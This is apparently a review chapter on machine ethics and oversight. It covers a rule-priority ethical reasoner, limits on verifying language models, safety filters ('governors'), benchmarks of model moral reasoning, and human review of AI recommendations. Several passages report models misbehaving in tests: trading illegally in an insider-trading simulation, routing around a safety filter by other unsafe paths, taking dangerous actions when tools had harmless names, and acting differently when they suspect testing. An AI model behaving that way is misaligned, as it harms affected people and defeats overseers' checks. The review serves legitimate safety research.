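*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes using explicit ethical rules throughout an AI system's development. The name adapts "model raising", the idea that language models should learn values from the start of training. Under the proposal, a formal reasoner would choose between candidate actions, and its verdicts would also supply training examples.

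Drechsler and Plump wrote the core of this reasoner as a small program in C. Each candidate action has yes/no flags for facts such as whether it endangers life or involves a lie. Each rule has a numbered priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 70 for autonomy, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. To compare two actions, the program starts at the highest priority and works down until it reaches a level where one action breaks fewer rules than the other.

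In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life, and lying breaks the truthfulness rule. The two actions first differ at priority 100, so the program selects the lie, although nobody wrote an exception for lying to attackers. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that its rules don't determine which to take, and a person can then choose or add a rule.

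A rule can also be "hard", which means that the program rejects any action that breaks it if an alternative breaks no hard rule. Drechsler and Plump make non-discrimination hard and illustrate it with a discriminatory action that would avoid a minor inconvenience. But the program checks hard rules before it applies any priorities, so it would also reject a discriminatory action that would save a life, and the person would die. Some people may accept that result, but others would want to know about it before they approved the table of priorities.

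The program contains no trained model, and the paper supports it with worked examples. Any guarantee would cover the choice between actions once someone has set the flags. If someone wrongly flags a manipulative message as harmless, the program can follow its rules and still choose it.

### What a proof depends on

As with the robot that followed Asimov's laws, proving that a system follows a rule is not evidence that the rule is right. If the consequence engine put the robot's safety ahead of the human's, it would keep both driving on and waiting as options in the example above, because neither harms the robot. The human falls either way, so the robot would drive on. A model checker could also prove that this engine always applies its priorities correctly. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) raises the related worry that people who can build an ethical robot could also build an unethical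 one.

The proof also depends on a model of the world. In the grid model, the robot can cross any distance in one step, but the physical robot sometimes ran out of time to reach both humans. Luckcuck calls the difference between model and world the "reality gap" and recommends runtime verification, in which a monitor compares the working system with its specification. The monitor can catch a wrong assumption that nobody noticed during design, but only if the specification covers it.

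Missing inputs are harder to catch. A proof that the warehouse system never recommends dismissing a worker whose file records an illness would not protect the worker in the example, whose file has no such record.

Translating a rule into logic can also introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents built on large language models. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

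The work of writing proofs used to be a serious obstacle even when the specification was clear. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, a verified core for an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code needed about 165,000 lines of proof, and verifying it again after one later addition took about a person-year. Donaldson reports that AI models have been far better at writing proofs since late 2025. Nobody has to trust the model, because an ordinary program checks each proof. As proofs become easier to write, it becomes more important to word the rule correctly, since the checker will also accept a proof of a badly worded rule.

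### Why large learned models resist proof

Unlike the consequence engine, a large language model has no explicit rules or short list of outcomes, and it accepts almost any text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token inputs. A verifier that can only query the model and read its answers may have to try every possible input. Verification becomes practical only when the permitted inputs have a structure that can be described compactly, so a form with a few fixed fields is a much better candidate than an open conversation.

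Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of arbitrary language models with current techniques. Even with better techniques, no one could prove that a model obeys a rule against manipulation without a precise definition of manipulation in text.

### Filtering an unverified system

One approach is to leave the learned model unverified and put a small, verified component between it and the world. Luckcuck calls this component a governor, after the mechanical device that keeps an engine within its limits. The governor blocks any action the model proposes that falls outside the permitted range. Only the governor has to be proved correct, and it can be simple enough to make that feasible.

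The evidence for filters of this general kind is mixed. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of household agents in which monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. In another study, of transaction agents, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. That result comes from a single study and may not generalise, but it fits the grid example, where checking one action at a time did not keep human 2 out of the hole.

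A governor also has to detect violations. Sensors can detect a collision fairly directly, but judging whether a message is manipulative would probably require another learned model, which would be just as hard to verify as the original model.

Filters are more promising for rules about procedure. Drechsler and Plump give the example of a rule that lets a system take a dangerous action only after a person has validly authorised it. A program can enforce this rule without understanding the case. In Australia, such a filter could have stopped the benefit cancellations that went ahead without an official's decision. It could guarantee that an official had approved every cancellation, but not that the official had considered the job seeker's circumstances.

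## Testing the moral judgement of AI models

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model follows an ethical rule, so researchers have to test its moral judgement by giving it cases and observing what it writes or does. The simplest tests, such as those run by Delphi's developers, compare the model's verdicts with people's answers. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but a model can reach the same verdict as a person for a bad reason. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that researchers rely too much on verdicts, curated scenarios and the assumption that each case has a known right answer.

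### Moral Turing tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether a questioner could tell them from people in a written conversation. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser applied the idea to morality in 2000. They noticed that a questioner might recognize a machine because it was more ethical than a person, so they also described a comparative version. A judge reads about something a person did and something a machine did, without knowing which is which, and picks the less moral action. The machine passes if judges don't pick its actions more often than the person's.

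In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without saying who wrote which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. When asked to guess the source, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's answers seemed too good. GPT-4 therefore did well on the comparative version of the test, which is based on ratings of quality, but failed the original version, which requires that people be unable to tell a machine's answers from a person's.

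Dillion and colleagues (2025) used a tougher comparison, the New York Times advice column The Ethicist, and found that an AI model could rival its writer in perceived moral expertise. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take this as a reason to find out what tests of moral reasoning measure, whether or not people's trust is justified.

In 2016, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued against moral Turing tests because a machine can pass by deception or with poor reasoning, and because being no worse than a person may be a low standard for a machine that could do better. They preferred to verify that a system's reasoning is transparent and accountable, which is hard to do for a language model. Their objection also applies to the newer results, because readers' ratings partly measure how well an answer is written. For example, a borrower may find a lender's refusal letter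 thoughtful without knowing whether the refusal was right.

### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) scores how models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas, whichever conclusion they reach. In some, the model advises a person, and in others it has to act, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what the reasoning should include or avoid.

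Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The score is in essence the weight of the criteria that the reasoning satisfies, as a share of the total. Reasoning satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. An invented rubric for the warehouse case might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
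| Considers that illness might explain the drop in output | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends asking the worker before deciding | +2 | No |
| Considers colleagues who have to cover the work | +1 | Yes |
| Recommends dismissal on the output figures alone | −3 | Yes, by avoiding it |

The answer satisfies criteria worth 7 out of 9, or 78%, although it never suggests talking to the worker.

Marking thousands of answers by hand would take too long, so an AI model marks them. The researchers checked several candidate graders against human experts on 100 dilemmas and chose OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b. It scored 76.3 in its worst category, on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. The best grader, GPT-5, scored 77.5 and cost about eighty times as much. Either grader would disagree with the experts fairly often, although the experts didn't always agree with each other.

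Fourteen models, most of them from 2025, met on average 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about logical process, meaning how the model weighs competing considerations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, missed that students who rely too heavily on an AI chess tutor might play worse in their next tournament. Larger models did not reliably score higher than smaller ones from the same company, and scores on maths and coding tests barely predicted these results.

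There are two reasons to be careful with the low figures. First, they come from the models' "thinking traces", the working that a model writes before its answer, and for some commercial models the researchers could see only a summary, which may leave out considerations that the model took into account. Second, experts wrote their own reasoning of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, and their best attempts averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. This was done to check that the rubrics didn't favour one conclusion over another, but it also suggests that a short essay by a competent person will miss much of a rubric with twenty or more criteria.

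### A more optimistic reanalysis

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing what a good analysis should cover, while the models wrote an analysis. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and had the same AI grader check whether these included each of the philosophers' points.

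| Model | Philosophers' points captured in the model's rubric | Score of the model's open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |

Part of the gap is unsurprising, because an adviser has to be selective, and one who mentioned every consideration would be tiresome and possibly less helpful. But Zhu and Lazar also blame the wording of the philosophers' criteria, many of which require several things at once. In 5,181 cases, the grader checked the same answer against a philosopher's criterion and a model's criterion that made much the same point. The answers met 81.4% of the philosophers' versions and 89.4% of the models'.

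Zhu and Lazar then looked for criteria that were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allow. GPT-5.4 flagged and rewrote 44% of the criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

That jump is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any answer will do better against a more general criterion. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, satisfied 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten positive criteria, while the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4 satisfied 3,956. The rewritten criteria may be too easy to distinguish the two models, though the small model may also analyse dilemmas just as well. The rubric-writing result has a similar problem, since Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. They may well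 be right, in which case knowing those considerations is a poor guide to which model an employer should trust.

The reanalysis also depends on AI graders at nearly every step. GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, helped to match the criteria, rewrote the philosophers' criteria and judged which considerations appeared on only one side. On this measure, the models contributed 5,748 considerations that the philosophers lacked, and the philosophers contributed 2,542 that the models lacked. GPT-5.4's own rubrics had the best ratio. Zhu and Lazar counted a consideration only if a separate measure of textual similarity gave the same result. However, 2,559 of the models' extra considerations were about practical wisdom or framing, such as whether the analysis connects its reasoning to its conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not be moral considerations. The philosophers had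 slightly more extra considerations about consequences and harms than the models did.

The two papers are compatible if models can produce most of the considerations a philosopher would raise but leave many of them out of any single answer. An employer who asks a model whether to dismiss someone will usually read only one answer, and so could miss what it omits. Listing considerations also doesn't show that the recommendation follows from them, and Zhu and Lazar say their method cannot test whether it does.

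### Performance, competence and imitation

Haas and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance from moral competence in a *Nature* paper. Performance means producing morally appropriate answers, and competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that current models are not competent in this sense, though future ones might be.

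A model that advises against dismissing sick workers might do so only because their files resemble examples in its training data. It would then give the wrong advice when someone described an illness in unfamiliar words. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, for example when allocating organs in a hospital.

Moral competence is hard to test because models are trained on so much text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Classic dilemmas are poor test material because the training data probably includes both the dilemmas and decades of commentary on them. Haas and colleagues recommend using new cases,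 including one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. They also recommend changing one detail of a case at a time. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's judgement should take the party into account and not be affected by the day.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, think that models have mostly learned to sound moral, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They gave 13 models six moral dilemmas and had AI graders sort the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. About 86% of the answers fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. These scores are weaker evidence of imitation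 than they suggest, because a model that could reason from principles would also score high. It is more worrying that some models, including GPT-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choosing actions that fitted a lower stage. For most of the models, reasoning and choice broadly matched.

Not every apparent inconsistency in a model's moral reasoning is a fault. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked models to reason in four steps and found that the dominant ethical theory changed between consecutive steps more than half the time. A model might begin with duties and end with consequences. When the researchers made models use one theory throughout, accuracy on their step-by-step test fell from 60.8% to 53.4%. People also consider both promises and consequences, and few would reason better if they had to ignore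 one.

Kierans and colleagues argue that most tests miss half of moral reasoning, which they divide into predicting what people would judge and applying a moral principle correctly. The first task is to predict P(j | q, π), the probability of each judgement j on a question q in a population π. For the second, the model must give a judgement and a justification that validly follows from some moral theory, applied to the relevant features of the case. A model can succeed at one task and fail at the other. A questionnaire may show that a model treats harm as important. But a utilitarian who adds up everyone's harms and a Kantian who refuses to use anyone merely as a means could both give that answer, and they would often act differently.

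They also criticise rubric scoring because a model can earn credit for listing a consideration without using it, which is a problem for Zhu and Lazar's lists too. As a remedy, they propose a shared dataset, built with experts, of what each theory implies in particular cases, which would make it easier to check whether a model had applied a theory properly. A benefits agency would still have to decide which theory to use.

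Most test scenarios also make the model's task easier. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that ready-made scenarios highlight the morally relevant facts, whereas a personnel file mixes them with shift patterns and addresses. They score five abilities: identifying relevant features, weighing them, identifying the reasons they provide, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising when information is missing. Zhu and Lazar cite this study as evidence that models can match people under favourable conditions, while others cite it as evidence that models perform worse when given irrelevant detail. Both readings are possible, but a real file is closer to a test that includes irrelevant detail.

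### Verdicts that change with the wording

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes in presentation as minor as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant passages in front of moral questions. A pleasant passage might describe a picnic and an unpleasant one a foul smell. On easy questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the moral action by an average of 30 percentage points. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help and made some worse.

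Emotion explains only part of the 30-point drop in the probability of the moral action. An unpleasant passage lowered that probability by at most 9 points compared with a neutral one, so much of the drop came from adding any text at all. Emotion mattered more when models judged other people. Unpleasant passages made Gemma 3 4B more likely to call someone's behaviour wrong, by 48 points compared with no passage and 53 points compared with a neutral one. These are small models, and the effects on GPT-4.1 were weaker. Shaw and colleagues also cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful, so irrelevant influences can affect human decision-makers too.

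*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) found large effects in nine much stronger models. The researchers put each model in three simulated jobs: monitoring a chemical leak under instructions to wait for legal review, deciding whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and answering a question about a bank's data policy when the instructions favoured sending a link. Either choice was defensible in the basic version of each case. The researchers tested whether each model chose consistently.

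They used five wordings of each scenario and raised the stakes in five steps. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a given action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points somewhere. Another measure was decisiveness:

D = 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p)

Here p is how often the model takes the action at each level of stakes. D is 1 if it acts every time or never, and 0 if it acts half the time. In the data-policy job, six models had a D below 0.20, so the same prompt often produced opposite decisions.

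The other measures were whether choices moved steadily in one direction as the stakes rose, and whether the model chose correctly once everyone involved wanted the same thing and the rules allowed it. The overall score was the geometric mean of the four measures, so a model that rarely changes its choice can still score well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall score in the data-policy job, 0.81, because it always disclosed the information in the ambiguous cases. But it sometimes still disclosed the information after the legal team had said the documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link. It scored 0.43 on the last measure, which means it chose correctly in about 72% of the cases with a clear answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

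Libert and colleagues conclude that today's agents may not be the kind of thing anyone can align with human values. Their three scripted scenarios, each with one yes-or-no choice, are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Their narrower finding, that a result from one wording is little help in predicting how a model will behave under another, is well supported. Similarly, Yorke found that equally accurate versions of a labelling system disagreed on a quarter of the questions.

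### From answers to conduct

A model that gives a sensible written answer to a dilemma may still act differently when it has a task to complete and tools to use. Its conduct can also depend on settings unrelated to ethics. Libert and colleagues ran seven models through a simulated insider-trading scenario, varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120b refused to trade illegally at every temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at the lowest temperature and 53.3% at a mid-range one.

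Shaw and colleagues cite two studies that found a gap between the values that models state and the values that their actions imply. Libert and colleagues cite another study, in which models were significantly more likely to take dangerous actions, such as synthesising chemical weapons, when the tools for doing so had more harmless-sounding names. An essay question about whether to follow a safety rule would be a poor substitute for these tests, because a model doesn't have to break the rule to finish the essay.

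Models also often suspect that they are in a test, so their good conduct there may not carry over to ordinary work.

### What a result licenses for one job

Suppose the warehouse company wants to know whether an AI agent can recommend dismissals. A high score on a general benchmark justifies little more than trying the agent out. In Libert and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in the chemical-leak job and 0.21 in the data-policy job. The company needs to test the agent on dismissal cases like its own, with the same model version, instructions, tools and temperature it intends to use.

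The company could take past personnel files and prepare several versions of each. Some would have different wording or an irrelevant complaint about the smell in the canteen, and the agent's recommendation should stay the same. Others would add a doctor's note, and the agent should then no longer recommend dismissal. The company should also include files with an unexplained drop in output and no record of illness, to see whether the agent asks for more information, which the original productivity system could not do. If the agent can send letters or change records, the test must also cover how it uses those tools.

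Suppose the agent is tested on 300 randomly chosen files about sick workers and never wrongly recommends dismissal. Its true error rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate would make no mistakes in 300 independent cases about 5% of the time. If the company handled 2,000 such cases a year, that rate would mean about 20 wrongful recommendations. Several versions of one file don't count as independent cases, because the agent is likely to get them all right or all wrong.

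The company could then claim, with reasonable confidence, that this set-up makes this mistake in no more than about 1% of cases like these, and use the claim as evidence in an ethics assurance case. The claim would not cover promotions or a workforce with very different files, and the company would have to repeat the test after changing the model or its instructions. It should also give the same files to the managers who make these decisions now, because their error rate may be higher or lower than 1%.

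## How human review works, where it fails and what improves it

An AI agent that does well in tests will still get some cases wrong. Organisations usually rely on human review to catch these mistakes, in which a person examines the agent's output and has the power to change it. But the reviewer can also change a correct output, so review does not always reduce the number of mistakes.

### One review from start to finish

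A manager who reviews every dismissal the warehouse system recommends sees only the cases the system has selected. If it recommends dismissing 40 of 2,000 workers, the manager gets 40 files and has no reason to open the other 1,960. Review might prevent a wrongful dismissal, but it won't find the worker who meets the target by skipping safety checks.

Each file shows a worker's output, the target and the recommendation. It doesn't show that one of the workers was ill, so even a careful manager would find nothing in that worker's file to contradict the recommendation. The manager can catch the mistake only by knowing the worker or by calling to ask.

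The manager also sees the recommendation to dismiss the worker before making a judgment. A manager with automation bias will tend to discount evidence against the recommendation. They might notice that the worker had four good years before the sudden drop, but assume that the system has taken that into account. Other people make the opposite mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes research on "algorithm aversion", a distrust of machine advice that grows after people see a machine get something wrong, even if it is still more accurate than people overall.

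Finally, overriding a recommendation can mean more work and a greater risk of blame than approving it. Approving a dismissal may take one click, while rejecting it may mean filling in a form, ringing the worker and explaining to a regional director why the warehouse is keeping someone who misses the target. If the override is a mistake, the manager is plainly responsible. A manager who approves a bad recommendation can point to the system, though reviewers sometimes become scapegoats for a machine's errors too.

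### When review reduces errors

Let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds. If, to use invented figures, e = 5%, d = 40% and f = 2%, the machine gets 50 out of 1,000 decisions wrong. The reviewer corrects 20 of these and misses 30, but also overturns 19 of the 950 correct decisions. That leaves 49 wrong decisions, or 4.9%, which is one fewer than if nobody had reviewed the 1,000 cases.

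Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer's corrections outnumber the new mistakes, which means that:

d/f > (1 − e)/e

With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19. The reviewer in the example has a d/f of 20 and only just clears it. The same reviewer would do much better or worse with a different machine:

| Machine's error rate | What d/f must exceed | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
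| 20% | 4 | 13.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 7.8% |
| 5% | 19 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.6% |

So a reviewer who improves the decisions of a mediocre machine can worsen those of an excellent one. In practice d and f would probably change too, since people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. Still, an organisation that upgrades its software shouldn't assume that last year's review process still helps.

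The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, though they often aren't equally bad. The warehouse manager sees only recommendations to dismiss, so missing an error means someone is wrongly dismissed, while wrongly overriding a recommendation means the company keeps someone it could fairly have dismissed. If the first mistake is ten times as bad as the second, review is worth having once d/f exceeds 1.9 instead of 19.

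The benefit of review also depends on the error rate among the cases that reach the reviewer. If a system settles the clear cases and passes on the doubtful ones, a larger share of the reviewer's cases will contain errors, and review is more likely to be worthwhile. This works only if the system can identify the doubtful cases. In Yorke's labelling experiment, the share of outputs that a confidence rule flagged depended heavily on the set-up.

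Nobody can measure e, d or f without knowing which decisions were right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the "unbiased true outcome" is unstable for an important subset of oversight tasks, which makes it hard to show that automation bias has influenced a reviewer. According to the paper, expert testimony is for now the only viable way to prove it. The formula is therefore most useful where people already agree on a standard, such as the rule against dismissing someone solely for output lost to illness. It is much less useful when a bank and its customers disagree about which refusals are fair.

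### What reviewers do in experiments

Beck and colleagues measured how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions and how often they reject correct ones. They gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that was correct "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, without an AI, to control the errors. Four of the last seven suggestions were wrong.

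The workers judged about two-thirds of those seven suggestions correctly. Accepting every suggestion would have been right only 43% of the time, so review clearly helped. But few organisations would knowingly use a machine that is wrong more often than it is right. If the same workers checked a machine with a 5% error rate and rejected even one in ten of its correct answers, they would add more errors than the machine had made.

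The workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Only 21% of them accepted one correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity.

Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. As the researchers expected, the extra work led them to reject fewer suggestions and miss more errors. It also led them to reject fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for age, attitudes and other factors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because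 the workers were already doing their best.

Some errors are hard to see in any single case. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five job candidates for interview, and analysed 1,526 of these choices. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified, which let the researchers discard choices by people who weren't paying attention. Participants had four minutes, about a minute for each qualified candidate.

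Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI or when a simulated AI recommended one candidate from each group. When the AI recommended only the white candidates for a high-status job, participants chose a white majority 90% of the time, and they chose a non-white majority about as often when it recommended only the non-white candidates. The researchers also tested a milder bias, matching the level they had measured in real language models. The AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

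Participants who called the recommendations poor still shifted towards them in some conditions. If four candidates are about equally good and only three can go through, a recommendation is a reasonable way to break the tie. But the harm comes from the pattern across many choices, and each participant made only four.

About half of the participants first took a test that measures unconscious associations between race and status, like those used in some workplace bias training. The paper reports that taking the test could increase selection of stereotype-defying candidates by 13%. I would not give that figure much weight in a hiring policy, because none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

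The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment with professionals, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*. In it, 1,411 people who work in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some got recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias by nationality. Participants were more inclined to accept advice that matched their own prejudices, especially when it favoured candidates like themselves.

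A rate of 55% doesn't suggest blind obedience, and the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre's policy design team, even wrote in an earlier summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". But it should worry an employer that the professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the unfair one. Someone who overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often has a d equal to f, and can improve only on a machine that is wrong more than half the time. The experiment doesn't show that these professionals did this, because it compared two AI systems, not right and wrong recommendations within each.

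### Experts doing their own kind of work

Many experiments on reviewers use people with no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine paid crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Others gave experts tasks unlike their usual work. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their usual work, as they did in all four studies that found none.

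That is encouraging for hospitals, but it rests on a few studies that also differed in other ways. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions, which are harder than diagnoses because much of what matters isn't in the data. Parole and lending decisions depend on predictions, so the experts who make them may be more prone to the bias than radiologists are.

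The Joint Research Centre's participants were professionals too, and they still followed both AI systems equally, possibly because a loan officer can't see discrimination in a single application the way a radiologist can see on a scan whether the AI has marked a tumour or a shadow. If so, expertise helps reviewers catch errors that are visible in one case, and someone else has to look for errors that show up only across hundreds of cases.

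### Competence, time, information and authority

Reviewers need the right skills for the errors they are supposed to catch. The emissions workers could compare digits but mostly couldn't apply the accounting rules, and trying harder would not have taught them how. A doctor who checks an AI's treatment advice needs medical knowledge, while an auditor looking for bias across a hospital may need statistics more.

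Reviewers' attitudes to AI matter as well. Some of the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and the sceptics among them were more accurate. They missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Most of the suggestions in that experiment were wrong, which favoured sceptics, so they might not do better when checking a machine that is right 95% of the time.

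The evidence that more time makes reviewers more accurate is mixed. Workers who spent longer on the emissions task were more accurate once the researchers controlled for other factors, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Extra time probably helps most when reviewers can use it to gather new information. A warehouse manager with an hour to review 40 files has 90 seconds for each, which is enough to reread the output figures but not to call the worker and ask what happened.

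Reviewers need more than an override button to have authority over a decision. Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre often put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Training will not remove a manager's incentive to approve dismissals if the manager's bonus depends on the warehouse's output.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge whether a recommendation is wrong and another correct it if it is. The first person would then have no reason to approve a bad recommendation just to avoid the work of correcting it.

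### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer can also record a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied more on AI when they saw its advice first. When people formed their own view before checking it against the AI's, they used the advice more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, attributes the benefit to independence. Two checks protect best against errors when they make different mistakes, and a reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first is more likely to make the same mistakes as the AI.

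In the warehouse, the manager would read the file without a recommendation, write "keep", "dismiss" or "need to know more", and only then see what the system recommended. If the recommendation differed from the manager's answer, a second manager could look at the case. The company would also learn how often its managers are wrong without help, which it needs to know to judge whether the system is an improvement.

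The drawback is that the manager has to work through every case from the beginning, which uses up much of the time saved by using AI. An organisation could limit this to a random sample of cases or to the decisions with the worst consequences. Working this way also doesn't settle whether the manager or the AI is right when they disagree. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warns that experts may lose accuracy by trusting their own judgement over better advice.

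### Measuring the reviewers

An organisation can estimate d by planting cases with recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading these cases throughout the work. To estimate f, the organisation also needs cases with recommendations it knows to be correct. A few dozen cases give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 40%, but the true figure could easily be 28% or 54%. Someone also has to make sure that no real worker gets a dismissal letter because a reviewer missed a planted error.

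A checker may catch planted errors more easily than the machine's own. To test for this, Ghanem, who writes about AI systems that build and test software, proposes dividing the share of the machine's own errors that the checker misses by the share of independently planted errors it misses. A ratio of 1 means the checker does equally well on both, and a higher ratio means the checker and the machine tend to fail on the same cases.

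Suppose, for example, that half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The machine is wrong in 1% of the easy cases and 9% of the hard ones. The reviewer misses 20% of errors in easy cases and 80% in hard ones. If the organisation plants errors evenly across easy and hard cases, the reviewer will miss half of them. But 90% of the machine's own errors are in hard cases, so the reviewer misses 74% of the machine's errors overall. The ratio of the two miss rates is about 1.5, and the test gives d as 50% when it is really 26%. Planting mistakes that the machine has made in the past would give a better estimate.

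Override rates are easier to collect but easier to misread. In the earlier illustration, the reviewer's override rate of 3.9% is close to the machine's error rate of 5%, but only 20 of the 39 overrides per 1,000 cases are right. A very low rate is more informative. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers override 0.5%, they can't be correcting more than a tenth of its errors.

The same problem affects the figures from Utah's prescription pilot. When the physicians disagreed with the AI, they may have caught bad renewals or blocked good ones. To find out, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the renewals they approved and the ones they rejected, preferably without knowing which were which.

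Reviewers should see these results as well. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends continuous monitoring and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For example, a chart of the last 500 applications might help a loan officer notice discrimination that they can't see in a single application.

### Showing reviewers the machine's bias

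Another idea is to warn reviewers about the AI's bias while they decide. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 Americans who had no special expertise. Participants read profiles based on the COMPAS data and granted or denied parole without AI, with a simulated AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of how biased the AI supposedly was and against whom. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the researchers generated the charts at random.

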